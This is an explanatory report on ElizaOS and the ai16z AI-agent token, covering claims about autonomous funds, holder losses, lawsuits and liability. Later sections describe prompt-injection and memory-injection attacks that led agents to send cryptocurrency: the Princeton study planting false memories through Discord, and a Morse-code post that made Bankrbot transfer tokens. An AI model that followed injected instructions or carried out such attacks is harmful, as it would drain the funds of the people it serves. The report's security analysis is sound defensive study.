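# ElizaOS and the debate over AI agents that hold and spend money

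## What is ElizaOS, and have its agents really controlled money?

ElizaOS is open-source software for building AI agents. These are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting a message or sending a payment, to reach a goal. Its lead developer is Shaw Walters, founder of Eliza Labs. The software came out of ai16z, a cryptocurrency project that Walters launched in October 2024 and presented as an investment fund run by an AI. In under three months, buyers pushed the total market value of the project's token, also called ai16z, above $2 billion.

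The software, the fund and the token are easy to confuse because the project used the same names for all of them. Anyone can run the software without owning a token or dealing with the fund. The fund was a pool of assets, and the token had its own market price, far above what those assets were worth. ai16z became famous for its promoters' claim that an AI would manage the fund's money. Whether an AI ever did depends largely on who could use the fund's keys.

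### Keys, tokens and DAOs

Cryptocurrency is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. To spend it, the owner signs a transaction with a private key, which is in effect a very long secret number. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not which person or program made it. A wallet is the software that holds the keys, and whoever can use the keys controls the money. A person and a program can both hold copies of the same key. To prevent one key-holder from spending the money alone, organisations often use a multi-signature wallet, which, as Cooney (2025) explains, needs several private keys to authorise a transaction.

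A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. Owning a project's token doesn't necessarily give the holder a claim on the project's assets. Many tokens are memecoins, which have little or no business behind them and whose price depends mainly on attention and jokes. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that pools money and votes through tokens, often without a registered company. A DAO's assets are called its treasury. The word "autonomous" in the name predates today's AI agents and doesn't mean that an AI is in charge.

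### From ai16z to ElizaOS

The fund opened on the Solana blockchain on 24 October 2024, according to ai16z (2024). It used a website named Daos.fun. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) describes how a creator on the site raises money in exchange for tokens and trades with it for a fixed term. If the fund does well, investors can redeem their tokens for its assets, or sell them if the market price is higher. The site was built as a general tool for setting up a hedge fund, and AI agents came to it later, according to blocmates' *A beginner’s guide to daos.fun*.

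The name ai16z played on a16z, short for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund's figurehead was "Marc AIndreessen", or AI Marc, an agent that Walters modelled on the writings of the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen. ai16z issued its launch statement under the agent's name, with the title "Founding AI". The real Andreessen posted about the project on X, and by 27 October the token's total value had reached $96.6 million. The treasury then held about $1 million, most of it in another of Walters's tokens, Degen Spartan AI.

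Sources disagree about the token's peak market value. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, which summarises a court complaint from April 2026, gives more than $2.6 billion on 2 January 2025, at about $2.47 a token. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) gives $2.72 billion on 9 January, and The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X* gives $2.4 billion. The first two accounts are unlikely to both be right, because the complaint also says the token fell 39 percent in the eight days after 2 January. Yu and colleagues found that the treasury peaked at about $23 million, so the money an agent might have managed was always less than one percent of the token's peak value.

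Chris Dixon, of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, confirmed on a podcast in late January 2025 that the firm had demanded a name change, and the project became ElizaOS. Between October and November 2025, the team replaced the ai16z token with ELIZAOS and raised the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. The complaint alleges that existing holders received only 60 percent of the new supply.

In August 2026, Walters announced that the token was "dead" and the foundation behind it was winding down, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The team had spent its remaining treasury on settling the holders' lawsuit. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* valued what was left at about $305,000. Walters kept the software and said he would continue developing it but never again attach a token to it.

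### How a payment passes through the software

*Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), the team's own technical paper, describes how an operator sets up an agent. The operator writes a character file, which sets the agent's personality, background knowledge and language model. They then connect the agent to services such as Discord or X and add plugins for anything else it should be able to do.

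Suppose a user on Discord now asks the agent to exchange some SOL, Solana's own currency, for another token. Components called "providers" first collect relevant facts, such as the wallet's balance, current prices and the earlier conversation, and insert them into the prompt. The model receives that prompt together with a list of "actions", the things this agent can do. Each action has an identifier and a set of near-synonyms, so that differently worded requests can lead to the same one. The model selects the swap, but at this point it has only produced text and no money has moved.

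To make a payment, a plugin builds the transaction, signs it with the wallet's key and sends it to the blockchain. For Solana, the plugin can route swaps through Jupiter, an exchange service. Afterwards, "evaluators" extract facts from the conversation and store them in the agent's memory. Later prompts draw on that memory, so anyone who can plant a false memory may be able to misdirect a later payment.

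In this design, the model chooses the payment, ordinary code signs it, and the operator controls both. Gao and colleagues stress that every part of Eliza is a regular program "under the full control of its user", and they list support for human involvement among its features. An operator can remove the swap from the list of actions, require a person's approval before the plugin signs, or shut the agent down. An operator who has kept a copy of the key can also trade from the same wallet by hand, even when no agent is running.

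Many ElizaOS agents cannot trade. Yu and colleagues point out that the core software does not include trading, which comes from some of the more than 90 optional plugins in the registry. An agent without a trading plugin can discuss buying a token but cannot buy it. The number of agents built with ElizaOS therefore doesn't show how many handle money.

### Who ran the ai16z fund?

Under the plan for AI Marc, holders with enough ai16z tokens would pitch investments to the agent in a chat group. The agent would calculate how much it would have made by following each person's tips and adjust that person's trust score accordingly. It would weigh each adviser's score and token holdings when making decisions.

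When the token's price first soared, very little of this existed. ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), notes from a public discussion the day after the launch, describes the agent as posting and replying on Twitter by itself. The developers were still writing the code that would let it swap tokens, and autonomous trading was planned "in the near future". On 8 November ai16z (2024) reported AI Marc's first token swap, on a test wallet. The press sometimes confused what was planned with what the agent could already do. The Block wrote in October that the bot was "in charge of" the fund, but later in the same article quoted the project's promise that it would trade autonomously in the future.

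The crypto news site Protos was blunter. Its article *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated*, which the court complaint dates to 30 October 2024, reported that people were behind everything at ai16z and that no AI operated any fund on Daos.fun. Protos considered it a play on words to say that an AI manages money while a human controls the wallet's private keys. It cited no source inside the project and traced no transactions. It also mistook the token's market value for the fund's assets, so it reported that a treasury holding about $1 million had fallen from $96 million to $37 million. But the project's own notes support its main point, at least for the first weeks.

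What happened later is less clear. elizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, a project page on the agent, describes trust scores that came from simulated trades, with no custody of real tokens "at first". It then describes a "liquidation phase" in which the fund sold tokens by fixed rules. If a token's daily trading volume was under $500,000, the fund was to sell no more than $500 worth at a time, at least five hours apart. Above that volume, it was to sell into other people's purchases, in amounts equal to a random 20 to 40 percent of each. Most of the profits went into ai16z tokens, more than 200,000 of them by the time the page was written. At the peak price, those tokens would have been worth roughly half a million dollars.

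So some real trading very probably took place, and software may well have carried it out. But rules of this kind leave a language model almost nothing to decide. A short script could follow them, and traders have long used such scripts. Following these rules is quite different from judging pitches and backing the good ones, as an artificial venture capitalist would.

The project publicly claimed more than this. Around the time of its name change, elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* advertised "the first DAO led by AI agents", with more than $25 million under management and agents that used those assets to execute trades. The qualifications were much less prominent. The Q&A on the same page listed the "autonomous investor" among the things the team was still working on. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that humans would influence the agents' decisions to buy and sell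 memecoins "for now", and that agents able to operate autonomously and securely were an eventual goal.

The accusation came back in a lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs alleged that Walters and other insiders had controlled a fund they marketed as autonomous. In August 2026, Walters called the claim "ridiculous" and said the project had settled because it could not afford to fight. The remarks quoted by The Block do not address who held the keys or approved the trades, and the settlement does not establish this either.

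### What an outsider can verify

Yu, Zhao and Sui tried to answer this question for the whole market and found that AI agents mostly do not trade. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Such firms have little to gain from this finding, which makes it more believable. Their milder conclusion, that the market is immature but the basic model is not inherently flawed, suits their employers better and so deserves more caution.

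The researchers began with 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects and a smaller set of venture-backed ones. They kept the 1,035 that worked with blockchain-based finance, were mainly for investment and presented themselves as using AI. From these they picked 10 by hand, favouring the largest in each category and aiming for variety in strategy, funding and how much an outsider could observe. Five of the 10 gave investment advice or simulated trades. Two followed passive strategies, such as placing deposits where they earn interest. Three were counted as actively trading pooled funds: Axelrod, the ai16z agent (listed in the study as "ai16z / Eliza") and Alpha Arena, a live contest between trading models. That count is slightly too high, because the study's table lists Alpha Arena's funding as proprietary capital, not pooled funds.

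Yu and colleagues say their sample is not statistically representative, so three in 10 is not an estimate for the market. Yet they also write that the "vast majority" of agents do not trade autonomously, which 10 hand-picked projects cannot show. Their finding about wallets is sounder. Four of the 10 projects, including the ai16z agent, had public wallet addresses, and the researchers could not confirm for any of the four that software had executed the trades without a person's help.

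A blockchain does not record who or what decided to make a trade. Suppose the ai16z treasury swaps some SOL for a memecoin. The ledger will show the amounts, the time, the address and a valid signature. It will show the same things if the model chose the swap and a plugin signed it, if the model proposed it and a person clicked to approve, or if an employee made the trade by hand while the agent was offline. Publishing the framework's code does not help, because each operator's plugin settings remain private. The ledger also cannot prove that people made the trades.

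There are technical ways to narrow it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program is running inside it. If the wallet's key never leaves the sealed part, a signature is good evidence that the program made the trade, although someone still wrote the program. In October 2024, ai16z announced that it was working on this for AI Marc. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues still listed it as one of the things future systems could adopt.

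They also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and to Virtuals Protocol, a rival platform on which developers had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. The Virtuals team said that most of its agents were basic connections to outside services and that "not a ton" were at an advanced level of execution. The Eliza team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialist input. This evidence comes from a few conversations, not a survey, but both teams had good reason to present their agents as more capable.

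The Eliza team's remark is about how well models trade, not whether they control the money. A model with access to a key can trade badly and still be the one trading. The remark also may not hold for models newer than those of the study period, October 2024 to November 2025. It does give a good reason for the team to have kept people involved, and it fits the product the team told the researchers it was aiming for, a marketplace in which humans contribute private information and agents return advice.

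## Who lost money, and did agents help to push prices up?

Most wallets that bought into AI-agent projects lost money, no matter who made the projects' trades. The fullest figures come from Yu and colleagues, who followed 925,323 wallets holding the tokens of 11 Solana projects, seven of them built on ElizaOS. At the end of February 2026, those wallets were down a combined $191.7 million.

### What the holders lost

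The researchers worked from daily balances, not records of individual trades. They counted a day-to-day increase in a wallet's holding of a token as a purchase at that day's median price, and a decrease as a sale. They then matched sales to purchases "first in, first out", assuming that each wallet sold its oldest tokens first.

Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and 100 more at $2, then sells 150 at $1.50. The first 100 make 50 cents each and the next 50 lose 50 cents each, for a realised gain of $25. The remaining 50 tokens cost $100. If the price then drops to 10 cents, they are worth $5, an unrealised loss of $95 that leaves the wallet down $70 overall.

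The table uses the wallet counts and averages of Yu and colleagues. Multiplying the two gives each project's total.

| Project | Wallets | Average result | Total | Wallets that lost | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$14 | −$4.5M | 66.6% | $75.5M | $158.2M |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$84 | +$24.2M | 53.8% | $96.8M | $7.0M |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$38 | +$8.5M | 65.8% | $43.9M | $20.1M |
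| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$16,614 | −$165.8M | 78.1% | $56.7M | $28,900 |
| Seven others | 81,642 | varies | −$53.9M | varies | $3.2M | $345,200 |

Holders of ai16z lost about $4.5 million in total, a small sum for a token once worth over $2 billion. Two thirds of the wallets lost money while one gained $158.2 million, so the money mostly moved from some holders to others. The median wallet lost only $3.93, though a few people lost a great deal.

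The same holds across all 11 projects, where about 62 percent of wallets lost money and 28 percent made some. The top 1 percent of the winners, 2,590 wallets, took 81.4 percent of all gains, or $1.81 billion. They are under 0.3 percent of all wallets, though the study's abstract calls them the top 1 percent of wallets. Those figures imply that the winners gained about $2.2 billion and the losers lost about $2.4 billion. The headline figure of $191.7 million is the difference between the two.

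Aiccelerate DAO, a much smaller project, accounts for about $166 million of that difference. Only 6.2 percent of its wallets made a profit, and none made more than $28,900, so all the winners together gained at most $18 million. The rest of the loss cannot have gone to other holders in the study. The method may explain some of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell purchases from transfers, newly issued tokens or giveaways, so someone who received free tokens near the peak would appear to have paid full price and then lost nearly all of it. If the largest Aiccelerate wallets belonged to people like that, much of the $191.7 million loss is money that nobody spent.

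Without one wallet that lost $75.5 million, ai16z holders as a group would also be about $71 million ahead. The $158.2 million gain may not be cash, because a wallet that moved its tokens elsewhere when the price was high would count as having sold them. The study also gives two figures for the holders' combined gains at the peak, $3.85 billion in one place and just over $2.4 billion in another. Its finding that most wallets lost money is much more reliable than any of its dollar totals.

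A wider market decline explains part of the fall. SOL dropped 54 percent from its peak to its low during the study period, while the agent tokens dropped 93 percent on average. Bad trades by the agents do not explain the gap, since the projects' treasuries were still $34.3 million ahead on paper at the last snapshot. Holders lost money because the price of the projects' own tokens collapsed, and gains in a treasury did not reliably reach them.

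### Did agents push prices up?

Four practices could have inflated these prices. Shill accounts can praise a token while hiding their financial interest in it. One operator can run many accounts that pose as independent fans. In a pump-and-dump, insiders buy cheaply, drive up the price and sell to latecomers. A project can also attract buyers by claiming that an AI runs it when people do.

The best-known token promoted by an agent, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), has no connection with ElizaOS. The agent, Truth Terminal, is an X account that posts a language model's output. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, trained the model on his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The account often posted about the "Goatse Gospel", a joke religion based on an obscene internet meme. In October 2024, an anonymous user created GOAT on pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a memecoin. Truth Terminal soon endorsed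 it, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), and in little more than a week the coin's total value passed $500 million.

Other software was also involved. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes swarms of bots on X that looked for popular memes and advertised new coins based on them. An X user then asked Truth Terminal for a wallet address so that people could send it GOAT. It replied with one, and the price rose sharply. When GOAT reached 52 cents, the account's 1.93 million tokens were worth $1 million.

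People still made many of the important decisions. A person created the coin. Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which posts the account would reply to, and Truth Terminal could move money only through him. He reported holding 1.25 million GOAT of his own, then worth over $800,000, so he had a reason to want the promotion to work. But he had made the holding public, so Truth Terminal was not straightforwardly a shill account. Lazar doesn't say whether Ayrey disclosed the holding before the price rose.

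GOAT is a single case in which bots, human traders and a famous account were all active at once, so nobody can say how much the account's posts added to the price. There is more data on AIXBT, an agent on the Virtuals platform that comments on crypto projects on X and had over 300,000 followers by January 2025. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate* reported an average return of 19 percent on the tokens AIXBT promoted. Since fewer than half of them rose, some large gains must have pulled up the average.

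*Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path* (Khemani, 2025) concluded that AIXBT's posts caused surges, especially in AI tokens worth less than $100 million. Most of the tokens returned to normal trading within hours. The paper's most striking example is PIPPIN, which rose over 600 percent after a post on 9 January 2025. But PIPPIN's founder had recently announced a new software framework, which could have raised the price anyway.

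Neither analysis compares these tokens with similar ones that AIXBT ignored. That is a serious gap because AIXBT probably drew on what crypto users were already discussing, so it would tend to pick tokens that were already rising. The whole sector was also near its peak at the time.

Khemani was nearly certain that AIXBT wrote its replies without human help, because it sent more than 2,000 a day. He could not tell who wrote its hourly posts, which were the ones that recommended tokens. The developers controlled the information that went into the model, so a project could have paid them for favourable coverage. He thought it more likely that they only chose which accounts and topics it followed. Undisclosed promotion through an agent was therefore easy, but he offered no evidence that anyone paid for it.

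Human promoters can move prices too. In research described by the Kelley School of Business, tokens rose 1.83 percent on average in the day after a crypto influencer's tweet but were down 6.53 percent after 30 days. Blaming the AIXBT surges on AI in particular would require evidence that AIXBT's posts had an effect that a popular human account's would not. No study has isolated the effect of AI agents' posts on token prices.

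The evidence about simpler bots is better. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,000 memecoins from pump.fun, looking for "comment bots", which post slogans about a coin under many names, and "bump bots", which repeatedly buy and sell the same amount of a coin. Each trade briefly puts the coin on the site's front page, so a bump bot draws attention to it with almost no risk. The researchers flagged a wallet if, for example, it had reversed its trades at least 50 times and ended up holding what it started with.

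Coins with comment and bump bots had higher peak returns, but the bots may not have caused this, since their operators may choose coins that are already doing well. A short script can do both jobs without a language model. Yale researchers studied an older market, using over a million tweets about 48 cryptocurrencies created between 2019 and 2021. Projects with more bot posts tended to have lower long-term returns, according to Blockworks' *Crypto returns are worse if Twitter bots drive engagement*. Together, the two studies fit a pattern in which fake attention accompanies a brief rise and a later fall, though neither shows that it causes them.

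X suspended the ElizaOS accounts in 2025, but the public record doesn't support treating this as evidence that the project ran fake accounts. Eliza Labs and Walters sued X in August 2025, and press reports of the dispute mostly give their side. They said that X had banned the company after it declined to buy an "exorbitantly expensive" enterprise licence, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025). The Defiant also reported a statement from Walters that X had demanded technical details in return for restoring the accounts. The suit alleged that X used the talks to learn how to build competing agents.

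No court decided who was right. Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025) records that a California judge sent the case to Texas in October because Eliza Labs had accepted a contract term specifying where disputes would be heard. In December, the two sides agreed to drop all claims, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025). MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reported that the court then dismissed the claims with prejudice, so Eliza Labs cannot bring them again. X's reasons for the suspension remain unclear.

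Manipulative trading is common among memecoins generally. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) found signs of manipulation in 82.6 percent of high-performing coins. The signs included wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to fake demand, and small purchases that sharply raise the price of a thinly traded coin. The figure probably overstates outright manipulation, because the researchers also counted concentrated ownership as a sign. It covers only coins that had done well, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

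Price charts alone are not enough to prove that an agent token was a pump-and-dump. Yu and colleagues see the same rapid rise and collapse as in a pump-and-dump, with early buyers gaining at the expense of later ones, but attribute it to excitement about AI rather than to coordinated trading. Evidence of deliberate schemes would have to come from particular wallets and messages. Most of the public evidence so far comes from lawsuits.

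False or exaggerated claims of autonomy are easier to document, as ai16z's own pages show, but their effect on prices is uncertain. GOAT's price plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing Truth Terminal's posts, so some buyers evidently cared whether the AI was real. But Protos reported in October 2024 that people were running ai16z, and over two months later the token peaked at more than $2 billion. Many buyers may not have seen the report, and others may have cared more about whether the price would keep rising.

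### The ai16z class action

In April 2026, the law firm Burwick Law filed a proposed class action against the makers of ai16z in federal court in New York (case 1:26-cv-03238) on behalf of Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain. According to ClaimDepot, he sued Walters, Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the ai16z DAO and 50 unnamed parties for everyone who had bought the token since its launch. His lawyers had identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses, while the figures of Yu and colleagues imply about 215,000.

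Pikabea mainly alleged that people ran a fund its makers had advertised as autonomous. He also accused insiders of trading on private information. According to the complaint, Walters said publicly in November 2024 that the project would not create a new coin, although he had been working on one for at least two weeks. When he released it on 19 November, its total value passed $80 million within an hour, and an older token called eliza fell about 87 percent. Citing blockchain data, Pikabea alleged that a wallet linked to an ai16z partner known as "Logan" sold just before the announcement.

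The complaint alleges that large holders also began selling ai16z itself the day after its price peaked. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* lists alleged sales of $2.52 million, $2.49 million and $4.77 million. Sales that size could push the price down, but they would be insider trading only if the sellers were insiders acting on private information.

Pikabea also alleged that in the move from ai16z to ELIZAOS in late 2025, 60 percent of the new tokens went to existing holders, 15 percent to undisclosed private investors, 10 percent to the team and contributors, and 15 percent to entities that the defendants controlled. He alleged that nobody had disclosed this split to the public beforehand. On those figures, someone who had held 1 percent of all ai16z tokens would end up with 0.6 percent of ELIZAOS, a 40 percent cut in their share. The cut would come from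 the tokens given to others, because the tenfold increase in the number of tokens did not by itself cost holders anything.

The suit had six claims: deceptive practices and false advertising under New York law, unfair competition and false advertising under California law, negligent misrepresentation, and unjust enrichment. None was for fraud, so Pikabea would not have had to prove that the defendants knew their statements were false. He asked for damages, including triple damages, and for control over the digital assets the defendants had obtained.

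The project was already running out of money. About a week before reports of the suit, its community log, ElizaOS (2026), recorded Walters's announcement that Eliza Labs was shutting down, with its treasury "trending toward zero" and its revenue targets missed. The lawsuit therefore emptied the treasury but did not start the decline. A later entry, ElizaOS (2026), quotes no court filing in the project's defence, but records a core developer's response that the suit was without merit and that the team had code to prove it had built everything it promised. Code could show that the software existed, but not who had run the fund.

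The defendants settled before any reported ruling on the facts. The only public account of the terms is Walters's remark, reported by The Block, that the holders got "the rest of what we had". As of 5 August 2026, the day after Walters announced the settlement, Castro (2026), in *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement*, found no terms in public filings, and Burwick Law had issued no statement. The Defiant estimated the remaining treasury at about $305,000. If the holders received all of it, the 3,945 wallets would get an average of roughly $77 each before legal fees.

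Walters describes a settlement with a group of holders. In a US federal class action, a settlement binds buyers who took no part in the case only if the court certifies a class and approves the terms. Neither Walters's account nor the press coverage mentions the court doing so, or explains how the case formally closed. Other buyers may still be free to sue, but there would be little left to collect.

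Walters also argued that he could not be a scammer, because he had once had $25 million in his wallet and never sold it. Castro points out that this doesn't answer the insider-trading allegations, which mainly concern other people's wallets. Whose money he meant is also unclear. If it was his own, the remark is relevant only to whether he profited. But the fund had advertised about the same amount in assets, and if he meant those, he was saying that he personally could have spent them.

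The lawsuit over Zerebro, another AI-agent token, goes further and accuses the project's founders of making up their technology, whereas nobody disputes that the ElizaOS software exists. The investor Jonathan Beckwith filed *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026) in the same court as Burwick Law's suit, about two months earlier. He alleges that the founders, Jeffy Yu (not the researcher Jay Yu) and Agustín Cortes, never built a working agent, and that their public code was little more than placeholder files.

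Beckwith also alleges market manipulation much more directly. He says that the founders took a large share of the tokens for free, used a network of wallets to create trading volume, and sold to buyers who thought the demand was real. His six claims include fraud and breach of contract, neither of which appears in the ai16z suit. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the loss data cannot refute them. Zerebro's holders were $8.4 million ahead as a group at the last snapshot, even though about two thirds of the wallets had lost money. If Yu and colleagues counted the founders' wallets, the founders' profits would help to hide the public's losses in that total.

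## Who is liable for an agent's trades, and what rules have been proposed?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that liability therefore usually falls on whoever developed, deployed or operated the agent. Which of them has to pay depends on how the money was lost. An agent can make a mistake by itself, follow a message from an outsider, or carry out the orders of an intruder who has taken over its controls. All three have happened to agents with real money, though no reliable source connects any of these losses to ElizaOS.

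### How agents have lost money

Lobstar Wilde, an agent running on a framework called OpenClaw, gave away a large holding by mistake in February 2026. Its operator, Nik Pash, described what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent $50,000, an X account and access to trading tools. Strangers created a memecoin in its name and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

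Then a software error crashed its session. In a new session, the agent reread its old conversations and resumed the habit, but it had lost track of the 52 million coins it owned. When a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, it bought roughly that much of the coin, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million coins for the new purchase and sent them.

Pash's figure of about $450,000 is close to the $441,788 in Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) gave roughly $250,000. Whale Alert also mentioned observers who suspected a decimal error, but Pash could read the agent's logs, and his explanation is far more detailed. All three estimates multiply the market price by the number of coins. The recipient sold some of the coins for about $40,000, and Pash had paid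 nothing for the original 5 percent.

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. The wallet was provided by Bankr, whose bot, Bankrbot, makes cryptocurrency payments on instructions posted to X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, which treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. CryptoSlate reconstructed the events from other posts and the transaction record because the original post has disappeared.

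The tokens were worth an estimated $150,000 to $200,000. Around 80 percent were returned, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, and the rest remained in dispute. A group of DRB supporters said the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details. Bankr's founder admitted that an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies as a safeguard against this kind of attack, but that a rewrite had removed the safeguard.

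Bankr said it held no keys and that whoever controls an X account controls that account's wallet. But BeInCrypto also reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer, so its software could evidently spend the money even if Bankr didn't formally hold the keys. About two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. According to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*, Bankr promised to reimburse every loss. It made that promise as a commercial decision, without admitting that the law required it.

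AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto projects, lost about 55 ETH, then worth roughly $100,000, in March 2025. Its maintainer blamed a break-in to its dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The Block thought the attacker might instead have manipulated the agent through posts on X, but it had no detailed technical analysis. If the maintainer was right, this was an ordinary computer break-in, and the main legal question would be how well the operator had secured the dashboard.

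PointGuard AI's *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH* attributes a loss of almost exactly this size to ElizaOS and to false memories. It appears to have merged the AIXBT theft with a Princeton study of ElizaOS. AIXBT ran on the Virtuals platform, and the researchers took money only from their own test agent.

### The Princeton study of ElizaOS

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then asked it for money in a reply on X. The agent sent 0.001 ETH on a test network. When they repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, it sent real money. Instructing the model to treat text from X as data, not as commands, stopped this simple attack.

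Planted memories, or "memory injection", were much harder to stop. ElizaOS kept one conversation history across users and platforms, and the researchers used Discord to plant a false record in it. When someone then requested a transfer on X, the agent sent the funds to the researchers' address. Defences in the prompt failed because the false record looked like part of the agent's own history. The researchers demonstrated these transfers only on test networks.

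They also built a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and over 500 attacks, and used it to test four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary malicious messages almost never worked on the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but planted memories succeeded 55.1 percent of the time. The benchmark put the false memories straight into the prompt, so this figure measures how often an attack works once a memory has been planted, not how easy it is to plant one. Newer models may resist these attacks better. Training a small open model further on examples of the attacks cut their success rate from 85.1 percent to 1.7 percent, but the researchers tested this only on single-step tasks.

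Walters replied that operators can require validation and authentication before an agent makes a payment, according to Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks*. Patlan answered that this would not help, because the attack changes where the money goes when an authorised person makes a payment.

Patlan is right about any control that checks only who is asking, but a control that checks the destination is different. Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved addresses, or confirmation through a separate channel such as email. They note that the list is awkward for anyone who often pays new people, and that separate confirmation defeats much of the purpose of automation. Asking the model to seek confirmation is weaker. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas explains that an agent in the Princeton tests could ask for permission and still use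 the attacker's address. The confirmation screen would have to take the address from the transaction itself, not from the model's description of it.

The developers have since changed the software. In November 2025, they merged row-level security, which can restrict the database records that each user may reach, according to ElizaOS's *INTEL REPORT* (2025). Keeping users' records apart should make it harder for a stranger on Discord to affect someone else's payment on X. The following month, ElizaOS (2025) reported fixing a separate flaw that let attackers extract secrets without logging in, and announced that an access token would become mandatory by default. ElizaOS's later description of the software lists wallet operations "with approval boundaries". But none of these announcements mentions the Princeton attack, and no published retest shows whether it still works.

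### Who would have to pay?

In the United States, the question of liability usually starts with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 allows programs to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Under the official commentary, such a program is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by programs, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

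An operator who gives an agent a wallet and tells it to trade can't normally escape liability for a bad trade by saying that the model chose it. A California law called AB 316 has set a similar rule for lawsuits over harm since January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that someone else was at fault or that the plaintiff has not proved causation.

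These rules protect people who deal with an agent, so they do little for Pash, whose own agent gave the coins away. His best claim would probably be against the recipient, since courts can order people to return money that someone gave them by mistake. The recipient could answer that Pash had authorised the agent to make gifts, and that it sent the number of coins it meant to send. A court would then have to decide whether to look for a mistake by Pash or by the agent.

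Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Because of a fault on Quoine's exchange, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from writing the program up to the time of the trades, and decided that he had not known of any such mistake. One judge dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

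The majority's approach suited a deterministic program, one that always produces the same output from the same input. The programmer had chosen the fallback price himself, so his reasons for choosing it were relevant. But Pash never set a rule for how many coins the agent should give a stranger with a sick uncle, so his knowledge when he set it up reveals very little about the gift. The dissenting judge's test may work better for language models.

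In the other two cases, the attackers are the obvious people to hold liable, if anyone can find them. Victims of the Bankrbot theft could also try to sue Bankr for negligence. Its founder's admission about the missing safeguard would help them, as would CryptoSlate's argument that spending limits, approved recipients or human confirmation could have reduced or blocked the loss. Bankr could point to its terms of service, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The case against xAI looks weaker because, although its model wrote the reply that triggered the loss, Bankr had created the wallet automatically and decided to treat posts as payment orders.

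AIXBT's operators seem to have lost money from the project's own wallet. The token fell more than 21 percent that day, so its holders lost too, but they had no automatic claim to the stolen ETH.

Framework developers are harder to hold liable. ElizaOS's developers release it under the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for damages. A stranger who loses money to somebody else's agent never accepted that licence, so it may not block their claim, but they would still have to show that the developers owed them a duty of care. The Princeton study could help such a claim, because developers who know about a specific flaw and don't fix it will find it harder to argue that the resulting loss was unforeseeable.

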